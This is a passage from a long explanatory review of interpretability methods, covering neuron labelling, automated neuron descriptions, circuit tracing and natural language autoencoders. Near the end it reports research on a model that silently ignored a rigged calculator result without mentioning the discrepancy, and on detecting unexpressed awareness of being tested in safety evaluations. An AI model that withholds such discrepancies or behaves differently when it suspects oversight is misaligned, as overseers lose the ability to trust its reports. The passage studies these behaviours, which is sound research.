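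Ordinary ablation can also make neurons seem less important than they are. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced all the activations in one layer with their averages, CLIP classified 52.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced only the layer's effects through later attention heads, it classified 29.6% correctly. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later parts of the network compensate for the ablated neurons. Many neurons also represent the same concept. Resetting a single unit to its earlier activation while CLIP processes the labelled apple might therefore leave the answer "iPod" unchanged, even if that unit had helped to produce it.

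## Language-model neurons described in a sentence

Goh and colleagues named CLIP's units by looking at the images that activated each one most. Researchers name neurons in language models the same way, using sentences instead of images, and the name can depend on which sentences they search.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The version they used summarises a sentence as 768 numbers, and they treated each number as the activation of one neuron. They ran the model on 164,246 questions from the website Quora. The questions that activated neuron 221 most were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others, so the neuron seemed to detect song titles.

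In a collection of sentences from Wikipedia, the neuron's top sentences began with a date and reported an event unrelated to songs, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In a third collection, from online novels, the top sentences showed someone pulling a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

Each of these patterns correctly describes the sentences that activated the neuron most strongly in one collection. The patterns differ because the collections contain different sentences, while the neuron computed the same function on all of them.

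Bolukbasi and colleagues then had two people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether a set contained a neuron's top sentences or random ones. Both people found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and 14% of the random sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are randomly weighted mixtures of all 768 numbers. So a clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is poor evidence that the neuron has a meaning of its own. Across four collections, each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns.

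The paper attributes the illusion mainly to how BERT represents sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the ten sentences furthest in any direction are often close together and have something in common. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the group furthest in a given direction differs between collections. People's readiness to see patterns adds to the illusion, and some annotators found far more patterns than others.

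Some neurons do seem to track something more general. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences in each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. By chance, this should happen for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs in a single collection, but it happened for 23–30%. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce in all four. Such a trend is hard to see in the ten top sentences because it spans the neuron's whole range of activation.

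### Describe, simulate, score

Reading sentences by hand is too slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the work to GPT-4, which described the neurons of an older OpenAI model, GPT-2 XL. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives excerpts that strongly activate a neuron. They are split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with the neuron's activation next to each. GPT-4 writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
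2. GPT-4 receives the description and some excerpts without their activations, and estimates the neuron's activation on each token.
3. The description's score is the correlation between the estimated and real activations, so perfect estimates score 1.

GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, and over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts that number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the neurons. OpenAI added that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Scores improved when GPT-4 revised its descriptions after thinking of possible counterexamples, but people still wrote better ones.

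Other research groups soon applied the approach to learned features. EleutherAI estimated that its version could describe 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At that price, the main difficulty is judging which descriptions are accurate.

### A perfect score for the wrong description

Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when an excerpt contains a dollar sign and 0 otherwise. The excerpts come from American business news, where dollar signs mostly appear in reports of company profits. GPT-4 describes the neuron as responding to "company profits", so the simulation predicts 1 for excerpts about profits and 0 for the rest. The table shows ten excerpts from business news and ten from a more varied collection.

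| Excerpt | Real activation | Predicted activation | Business news | Varied collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company profits in dollars | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Company profits in euros | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Price of a shirt in dollars | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Neither profits nor dollars | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

In both collections, the real and predicted activations are each 1 for exactly half of the excerpts, so their correlation is the share of excerpts on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. This is 1 − 0 = 1 for business news and 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 for the varied collection.

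The description was wrong even about the excerpts on which it scored perfectly. A million more excerpts from the same newspapers might not reveal the error, but editing a single excerpt would. In a report on profits, changing the dollar sign to a euro sign brings the activation to 0, while changing "profits" to "shirts" leaves it at 1.

OpenAI acknowledged that even high-scoring descriptions could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text because they are "simply describing a correlation".

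### An audit of the best descriptions

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each into a sentence, and the researchers recorded whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fitted the description. The researchers checked the resulting sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid.

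On average, only 64% of the text that fitted a description activated the neuron (precision), and 50% of the text that activated the neuron fitted the description (recall). The F1 score, which is high only if both precision and recall are high, averaged 0.56, compared with 0 when the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons.

One neuron, for example, was described as "days of the week". It activated on a sentence about a class on Wednesday but not on one about shopping on Thursday. It also activated on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

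Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, whereas a score of 0.8 was supposed to mean that a description accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activations. Their test is therefore arguably stricter than the claim behind the descriptions, and some of the missing recall probably comes from weak activations. This difference does less to explain the precision errors, since a neuron that really responded to days of the week should activate at least a little on "Thursday". Weak and moderate activations also matter, as Oikarinen and Weng's ablations of an image classifier showed.

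Ordinary language also makes the descriptions ambiguous. It is unclear, for example, whether the description "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" predicts an activation on question marks. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". If a neuron is described as responding to "pizza and related food items", a reader can't tell whether to expect an activation on "mozzarella" or "lasagne", and the test result depends on how the judge interprets the phrase.

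### Swapping activations between sentences

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as the descriptions suggest. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers would run the model on that sentence again, but give a neuron its activation from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year that the model uses for this task, the answer should change to 2001.

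They had found no task where changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour in this way, so they also swapped groups of neurons. They chose common concepts, such as numbers, verbs, and expressions of time and location, and devised tasks that depend on them, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. For each concept, they ranked a layer's neurons by GPT-4's score for descriptions of that concept, by how closely the neurons' activations followed the concept in the test sentences, and at random. For each ranking, they then swapped the top 1% of neurons, the top 6%, and so on up to the whole layer.

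Neurons with high GPT-4 scores changed the answers about as often as random neurons, except on numbers. Even on numbers, they did much worse than neurons ranked by how closely their activations followed the concept. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in this activation ranking produced 80% of the whole layer's effect. The activation ranking had an advantage because it used the test sentences themselves, but its results show that the layers did contain neurons that mattered for these tasks.

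The result is a good reason not to use the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit. It is weaker evidence about any single neuron, because the test counts only changed answers. A unit can contribute to the logits without changing the answer, as with the apple labelled "iPod", so measuring the logits would be a more sensitive test.

A neuron can also fail the swap even when its description is correct, because "responds to years" only describes what activates the neuron. The model may not use that neuron to work out the next year.

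### Which scores detect a bad description

Researchers have scored descriptions in many ways. Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 measures for two simple faults. Their example is a neuron that activates on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The last measure in the table, intersection over union (IoU), is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either.

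| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The common practice of showing people a unit's top inputs and asking whether they fit a description measures only recall. This is a serious problem because, if the correct description is "pet", recall alone can't distinguish it from "animal", which is too broad. Measuring only precision wouldn't be enough either, because it can't rule out "dog", which is too narrow.

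Oikarinen and colleagues tested each measure by starting with the right concept for a unit and the list of inputs that contain it. In one test they removed a random half of the list, and in the other they added random inputs until the list had doubled. A sound measure should give the altered list a lower score, and a measure passed if it did so for more than 90% of units in both tests. Only correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve clearly passed.

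Many of the other measures fail on units that rarely activate. Suppose a neuron activates on 10 of 10,000 texts, and a description fits those 10 texts and 10 others. The description is twice as broad as it should be, but its accuracy is still 99.9%.

Correlation passed when the researchers used all the inputs or a random sample, but failed when they took half of the inputs from those that activated the unit most strongly and half at random, which is how Bills and colleagues chose excerpts. With that sampling, the score fell in only 60% of the trials with added inputs.

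A description can get a perfect score and still be wrong, as an example from Huang and colleagues shows. A neuron activates only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The description is scored on ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. The first five all contain "2000", so the description predicts them correctly. The error appears only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If 0.1% of all excerpts do, the chance of this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the description will get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time.

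The two checks miss some faults, and Oikarinen and colleagues call passing them necessary but not sufficient. In the business-news sample, "company profits" would get the highest possible score on all five measures that pass, because nothing in that sample separates profits from dollar signs.

### Guarantees and their range

In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), from the same research group, derive how much data a score needs for several measures. They treat naming a neuron as machine learning in reverse, because it looks for a human label that matches part of a network rather than a network that matches human labels. This lets them reuse standard results on how far a score measured on a sample can differ from the true score.

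For accuracy, with n inputs and a list of C candidate concepts, the measured and true scores of all the candidates differ by at most

√( ln(2C/δ) / 2n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 pictures and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. For IoU, n counts only the pictures that activate the neuron or contain the concept. If there are 100 of these, the margin grows to 0.23, which is too wide to choose between most descriptions. A large dataset can therefore contain very little evidence about a neuron that rarely fires.

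Yan and colleagues also measure how stable a name is. They draw 100 new samples from the original pictures, allowing repeats, and name the neuron again for each sample. They list the most frequent names until these cover at least 95 of the 100 runs. For example, if the runs gave "bird" 60 times, "feather" 30 times, "branch" 8 times and "sky" twice, the list would contain the first three. The list shows uncertainty that reporting "bird" alone would hide. Yan and colleagues prove a lower limit on the probability that the list contains the right concept, provided that it was among the candidates and beats the others by a clear margin. However, the proof treats the runs as independent even though they all draw on the same pictures, so an unrepresentative collection could skew every run.

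The guarantees assume that the inputs come from the population the claim is about. If someone resampled the Quora questions 100 times, neuron 221 would probably look like a song-title detector nearly every time. Yan and colleagues motivate their work with a neuron in a chest X-ray model that seems to represent lung opacity but responds to hospital markings. If every opaque lung in the collection came with a marking, their method could not expose the mistake either. Someone would have to add X-rays that have only the opacity or only the marking, or edit the markings out.

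### Several descriptions for one neuron

A single sentence will be vague or incomplete if a neuron responds to several unrelated things. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) therefore provides several descriptions for each neuron. A language model drafts broad descriptions from text that strongly activates the neuron, then splits them into single conditions. A program groups similar conditions, and the language model revises one description from each group up to five times, using that description's correlation score as feedback.

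The method found about 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in the smaller Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Revision raised the average score by roughly 0.05 to 0.1, for example from 0.45 to 0.51 in one layer of Llama, but the paper compares the method with an earlier one only through examples. The averages come from the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer studied, which may have more meanings than most.

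A neuron may have fewer meanings than descriptions. For one Llama neuron, the paper lists the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for a particular institution or event, and the name of any populated place in the world. Each description includes the one before it, so they could be three guesses at how broad a single meaning is. Testing the neuron on a few dozen ordinary towns would show which guess is closest.

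As with the Spider-Man unit, even a correct list of triggers doesn't show which of them raised the activation on a particular text.

### Describing a unit by what it promotes

All of these descriptions are about the text that activates a unit. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) also describes units by their effect on the model's next word, much as Gandelsman and colleagues had described CLIP's neurons by their contribution to its output. The paper covers about 12,000 units, both neurons and learned features, from four language models.

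When a unit activates, it adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the model's internal state. Every token in the vocabulary has a matching list, which the model uses at the end to compute that token's logit. The first method, VocabProj, multiplies the unit's list by each token's list, entry by entry, and adds up the results. If we leave out a rescaling step, a unit with the list (2, −1) scores 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 for "war", whose list is (1.5, 0.5), and −2 − 1 = −3 for "recipe", whose list is (−1, 1). The unit therefore promotes "war" and suppresses "recipe". A language model then writes a description based on the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens.

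VocabProj does not account for what later layers do with the unit's contribution, and it works worse for units in early layers. The second method, TokenChange, intervenes on the unit. It runs the model on 32 random pieces of text with the unit set to a high activation and records which tokens' logits change most on average.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues evaluated the descriptions with an input test and an output test. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit according to the description and five that should not, and the description passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the researchers forced the unit to high activations while the model continued openings such as "I think". They did the same with two random units, and a language model had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the description,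 so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

Descriptions based on activating text did better on the input test, while those based on promoted tokens usually did better on the output test. The differences were often 15 to 30 points. Combining the two kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests. Even the best descriptions passed the output test only about 66% of the time for features of the state that passes between layers, and 45–50% of the time for units in the neuron layers that update it.

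The input test is lenient, because "dog" and "animal" would probably both pass for the neuron that responds to pets. The output test forces the unit to stay highly active at every token, which may never happen in normal use, so the text could show an effect that the unit doesn't have at its usual activations.

Output descriptions can also reveal gaps in the data on which input descriptions are based. Researchers call a feature dead if nothing in their dataset activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts for 1,850 dead features of Gemma-2, based on the tokens these features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the state between layers and 9% of those from the neuron layers. For most of the features that activated, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough.

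### Two correct descriptions of one unit

One feature that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied activates mainly on text about business and financial competition and promotes the word "war". Phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war" show how these two descriptions fit together, though they look contradictory at first.

Both can be correct because they describe different functions. The input description summarises how the weights leading into the unit make its activation depend on the text. The output description summarises how the weights leading out of the unit make the next word depend on that activation. If an engineer replaced the list (2, −1) with (−2, 1), the unit would promote "recipe" instead of "war", but its activation on any text would stay the same. The output description would then be wrong, while the input description would keep its score.

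The input and output descriptions often agree, probably because a text about a topic tends to keep using that topic's words. In a sample of 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests, the researchers judged the two descriptions similar for 41. For 23, the descriptions covered different aspects that together gave a fuller account, as in the "war" example. For another 23, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for the remaining 13 the researchers saw no clear relation.

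A description of what activates a neuron can leave open what the neuron does. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. "Activates on full stops" would be correct either way and could get a perfect score.

Suppose the "war" feature has an activation of 0.4 at the end of "The two airlines entered a bidding". Replacing "airlines" or "bidding" with other words would test why the feature fired. Setting the feature to 0 would test what effect it had and, if the list above applies directly, would lower the logit for "war" by 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.

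## Why a language model answered "Austin"

A model's answer usually depends on many features that affect one another in sequence, so explaining it requires tracing the connections between them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

Haiku continued the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Haiku might have done the same internally, or it might have memorised a similar sentence from its training data, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

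Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both a two-step route and a shortcut. Features that respond to Texas became active before Haiku answered, and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

### A readable substitute for part of the model

In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a neuron layer then processes it at each position. Because many neurons each respond to several unrelated things, the researchers trained a second network to imitate the neuron layers using learned features, which have a single recognisable meaning more often than neurons do.

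*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls this second network a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder takes the input to a neuron layer and predicts the layer's output. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the model's internal state at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer and all later ones. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and real outputs, plus a penalty on active features that keeps their number small. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active on average for each token.

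The imitation is far from perfect. The transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, adjusted for the size of the real outputs. The team also trained a transcoder for an 18-layer model that they used to develop the method. When this transcoder replaced all of that model's neuron layers at once, the most likely next token matched the original model's only 50% of the time. The team left out tokens that the original model predicted with high confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

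To explain a particular output, the researchers correct the imitation for that text. They record the transcoder's error at each layer and position and add it back as an error term. They also reuse the original run's values for the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between positions, and for the steps that rescale the model's internal state. The corrected imitation then produces exactly the same output as the original model.

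This match doesn't show that the features explain anything. If the features predicted nothing, the error terms would supply the whole output and the match would still be exact.

### Building the graph

With attention and rescaling fixed, each feature's input is a simple sum. The contribution of an earlier feature s to a later feature t is

contribution = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of s, and wₛₜ is the strength of its direct connections to t on this text. The activation of t equals the sum of all contributions if that sum exceeds t's threshold, and 0 otherwise.

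The following table uses invented numbers for a feature that promotes the word "Austin".

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution to "say Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" feature, directly | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Error terms | – | – | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 4.0 |

As in the modified vision transformer, these scores are the actual terms of a sum, and a source's score can differ from the effect of removing that source. If the threshold for "say Austin" is 2.5, setting "Texas" to 0 leaves a total of 2, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls from 4 to 0 even though "Texas" contributed only 2.

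An attribution graph shows these contributions as lines between nodes. The nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the likely next words. Even a short prompt can produce millions of lines, so the researchers prune the graph by removing the lines that matter least.

A feature can affect the output through other features, so pruning must account for indirect paths. The researchers convert the contributions to each node into shares of the total, ignoring their signs. In the table, "Texas" has a share of 0.5 and "Dallas" has a direct share of 0.1. If "Dallas" also provides 80% of the input to "Texas", its indirect influence is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which brings its total influence on "say Austin" to 0.5. The researchers calculate every node's influence on the output this way and keep the most influential nodes and lines.

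Default pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. In a graph for one acronym, the default setting kept 55 nodes, while a more conservative setting kept 236.

Researchers then label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and combine related features into groups. In the simplified graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", the word "capital" leads to "say a capital", and both paths lead to "say Austin". The graph also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", which are consistent with a shortcut.

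The labels are approximate. One of the "Texas" features, for example, activates on text about the state's law and government. Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels more thoroughly for addition, because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found several mistakes. One feature responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, though it had seemed to represent any sum ending in 5.

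### Replacing Texas with California

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on Haiku itself. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects of any changes. They then inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original activations.

Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the researchers inhibited "say a capital", Haiku gave answers that were not capitals.

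For the swap, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find features for California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, but places that were not US states sometimes needed a stronger activation.

This is good evidence that Haiku can use an internal representation of the state to choose the capital. The prompt still contained "Dallas", so the change inside the model must have caused the new answer. If the "California" features had only promoted words related to California, "Los Angeles" would have been at least as likely as "Sacramento". The answer suggests that Haiku combined the new state with the request for a capital.

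The result doesn't show that Haiku contains the transcoder's features as separate components. Another transcoder might divide the information about Texas among different features and still allow the same swap. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, call the Dallas experiment the best available standard. They note that the manipulated features belong to the transcoder, but that the test is still partly independent of it because the researchers observe the effect in the original model.

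The swap also doesn't show how much the original "Austin" answer depended on Texas. A strong signal for California could override a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, even if that shortcut would have been enough to produce "Austin" by itself. Inhibiting the "Texas" features can also overstate their contribution. Suppose they add 3 to the logit for "Austin" and their effect is proportional to their activation. Setting them to 0 lowers the logit by 3, but setting them to the negative of their original values lowers it by 6, twice what they contributed.

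To measure how much the "Texas" features contribute to the answer "Austin", researchers could set those features to 0, keep the direct contributions from "Dallas" unchanged, and record how far the "Austin" logit falls relative to that of another city, such as Houston. They could then test the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" by removing only the direct contributions.

Some of the agreement between the graph and the inhibition experiments is also automatic. The researchers fix activations up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer must match the graph's direct connections. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

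### When the replacement misses the mechanism

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They selected their published examples from these successes, and say that even these examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The Dallas case therefore shows that Haiku can reason in two steps on this prompt, but not how often it does so on other prompts.

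Ameisen and colleagues also ablated features, measured the effects on later features, and compared these effects with the graphs' estimates of influence. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the estimates are useful but may still be wrong in many cases.

The researchers then made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the changes in activations pointed in fairly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew considerably over further layers, so a single connection in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain of connections.

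The cross-layer design can also make a chain look shorter than it is. Suppose that in the original model, feature A activates B, and B activates C. A transcoder feature that responds to A can contribute directly to later layers, so the graph may show A activating C without B. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which separate transcoders for each layer show seven "Copenhagen" features in sequence, and the cross-layer version reduces these to features in the first layer. The separate transcoders also show "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph does not show.

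The penalty on active features can lead a cross-layer transcoder to skip intermediate steps. In small logical circuits whose real steps are known, the transcoder can reproduce the output while replacing a sequence of steps with a sum of single steps. So the direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" might hide an intermediate step that Haiku takes. The California swap supports the route through Texas but doesn't test these direct connections.

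In other cases, the graph omits the part that matters most:

- If a text has mentioned "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt", the graph traces the next word, "Sally", to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't explain why attention moved information from there, because the method treats attention as fixed.
- For an obfuscated request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the obfuscated words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why Haiku refused.
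- Haiku sometimes answers a question because features for "can't answer" are inactive, but the graph shows only active features.

Other groups have since used the method on models whose weights are public. Goodfire, an interpretability company, replicated circuit tracing for a simple mechanism. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring learned features, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind also worked together to replicate and extend the method. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists publicly available cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma.

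These projects make the method easier to check, but they don't repeat the Dallas experiment on Haiku, because its weights aren't public. The collaboration also included researchers from Anthropic, so it was not a fully independent test.

### Turning an activation into text

Someone has to label and group features for every new graph, which takes a lot of work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that produces readable text directly. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to restore it. In a natural language autoencoder, the compressed form is a short piece of text.

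The method starts with the list of numbers that represents the target model's internal state at one layer and one position in a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this whole list an activation, unlike the single number that a unit outputs. They process it with two modified copies of the target model:

1. The verbaliser receives the list in place of a word and writes four or five short snippets describing it.
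2. The reconstructor reads only those snippets and tries to reproduce the original list.

The score is the fraction of variance explained, which compares the reconstruction with a simple guess that always gives the average activation:

score = 1 − (reconstruction error / error of the average guess)

Both errors are average squared distances. If the average guess has an error of 10 and the reconstructor has an error of 3, the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

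An unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation instead of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to read pieces of text and describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This training alone gave a score of about 0.3–0.4.

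They then trained the two parts together. At each step, the verbaliser generates several descriptions of an activation and receives a higher reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction, while the reconstructor is trained on the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to its initial style. After training, the systems scored 0.6–0.8.

A score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the statements in a description are true. The training includes no check of whether they are true, and it doesn't directly reward readable text. Some early runs without the initial summaries ended in garbled text even as the score rose.

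The verbaliser might also encode information in its choice of words that only the reconstructor can decode. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French and reordered their snippets. These changes lowered the score only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The initial summaries probably matter a great deal, since they provide the descriptions' style and many of their concepts. If training starts from implausible descriptions, optimising reconstruction can leave nearly all of them implausible. So the descriptions are fluent and sensible partly because of how training began.

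### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku could plan a rhyme before writing the line that contains it. After a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active on the line break. Changing these features affected how the next line ended.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same opening to a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. The verbaliser's description of the activation on the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. To test whether this was related to the model's choice of rhyme, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description.

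They converted both versions back into activations and subtracted the rabbit result from the mouse result to get a direction from the rabbit description towards the mouse description. They then added a scaled version of this direction to Opus's real activation on the line break and let the model continue. One continuation compared the man's hunger to "a ferocious mouse" instead of a starving rabbit.

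The change worked about half the time. With a strong enough push, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some continuations were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may be spread over several positions, that it may matter more at another layer, or that reconstruction may not preserve it well enough.

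The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn an edited description into a change that affects the model as expected. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change may just have made the model more likely to output that word.

Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and it almost always gave an even one. They edited descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula, replacing "reward" with "penalty", and used the difference between the original and edited descriptions to change the activation there. Opus then gave more odd numbers than after a change in a random direction. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by promoting a word from the new text. But the original behaviour depended heavily on details of the prompt and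 settings, and the researchers had trouble reproducing it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Identifying a state and explaining its role

Šekrst and Geld object that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies an activation, not whether it correctly explains what the activation does. Their example is a state that is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". Suppose this information is enough for the reconstructor. The verbaliser could then add either of two explanations without changing the score:

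| Text about the state | Possible reconstruction score | Explains its role? |
|---|---|---|
| Active on apologetic words | 0.7 | No |
| The same, and the model is softening bad news | 0.7 | Yes, if true |
| The same, and the model is estimating the reader's social class | 0.7 | No, the account is false |

The scores are invented, on the assumption that the added explanations don't affect reconstruction. In practice the explanations often would, because any change to the text may change the reconstructed activation. Šekrst and Geld argue that the score would depend on how close the reconstructed activation is to the original, not on whether the added explanation is true.

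They make the same point about Texas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first suggests how Haiku got from Dallas to Austin. If both phrases led to the same reconstruction, the score would give no reason to prefer the first.

I think they are right that the score can't establish what a state does, but calling it "completely insensitive" to this part of a description, as they do in their conclusion, seems too strong. A planned word may affect the activation on the line break, so correctly saying that the model will end the next line with "rabbit" could improve the reconstruction. The score can therefore provide some indirect evidence about a state's role.

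Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether true statements help the reconstructor more than false ones. They deleted individual statements about the input text and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true statements worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false but related statements worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The differences were noisy, so the reconstruction score is only a weak check on a single statement.

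Šekrst and Geld interpret this as evidence for their view. A false statement about a related subject can still help locate the activation, which would explain why removing the statement hurts the reconstruction. They also point out that the test covered statements about the text, not about what the model was doing with it.

The descriptions contain many errors. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that the passage didn't mention. The rate of such false details stayed roughly constant during training. General themes were more reliable than details, and a statement was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes and checking important conclusions by other means.

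In one case, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the correct result was 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had calculated the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, because features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Opus was still processing the question, and its final answer depended more on this earlier result than on the calculator's.

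Checking is harder when nobody knows the correct explanation. In safety tests, researchers want to know whether a model represents the situation as a test even if its output doesn't mention one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a conversation as showing such awareness if at least one of 50 sampled descriptions referred to an evaluation. More than 5% of conversations met this criterion in 10 of the 16 tests. In seven of those ten, Opus never wrote that it suspected a test. In ordinary coding sessions, the figure was 4%, from two conversations, both about designing evaluations.

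They also rewrote test questions to sound more realistic, and the measured awareness fell or stayed the same. When they changed Opus's activations along a direction associated with being tested, measured awareness rose or fell as expected. They conclude that the descriptions can detect awareness that the model doesn't express, but can't show how confident the model is that it's in a test.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. But the state might represent artificial wording or the format of a benchmark rather than a belief about being tested. To help tell these apart, researchers could use real conversations in which students ask for help with exam questions, since these are ordinary use but resemble a test of the model. If the descriptions mentioned an evaluation of the model as often as they do in actual tests, they would probably reflect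 the format.

According to Šekrst and Geld, Anthropic introduced the method to the public as "turning Claude's thoughts into text". The phrase is stronger than the evidence supports, and the technical paper is more careful. Šekrst and Geld propose that reports should separate what identifies a state from claims about its role, and should treat those claims as hypotheses until an intervention confirms them. They also want developers to report how often checkable statements are false, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims that can't be checked.

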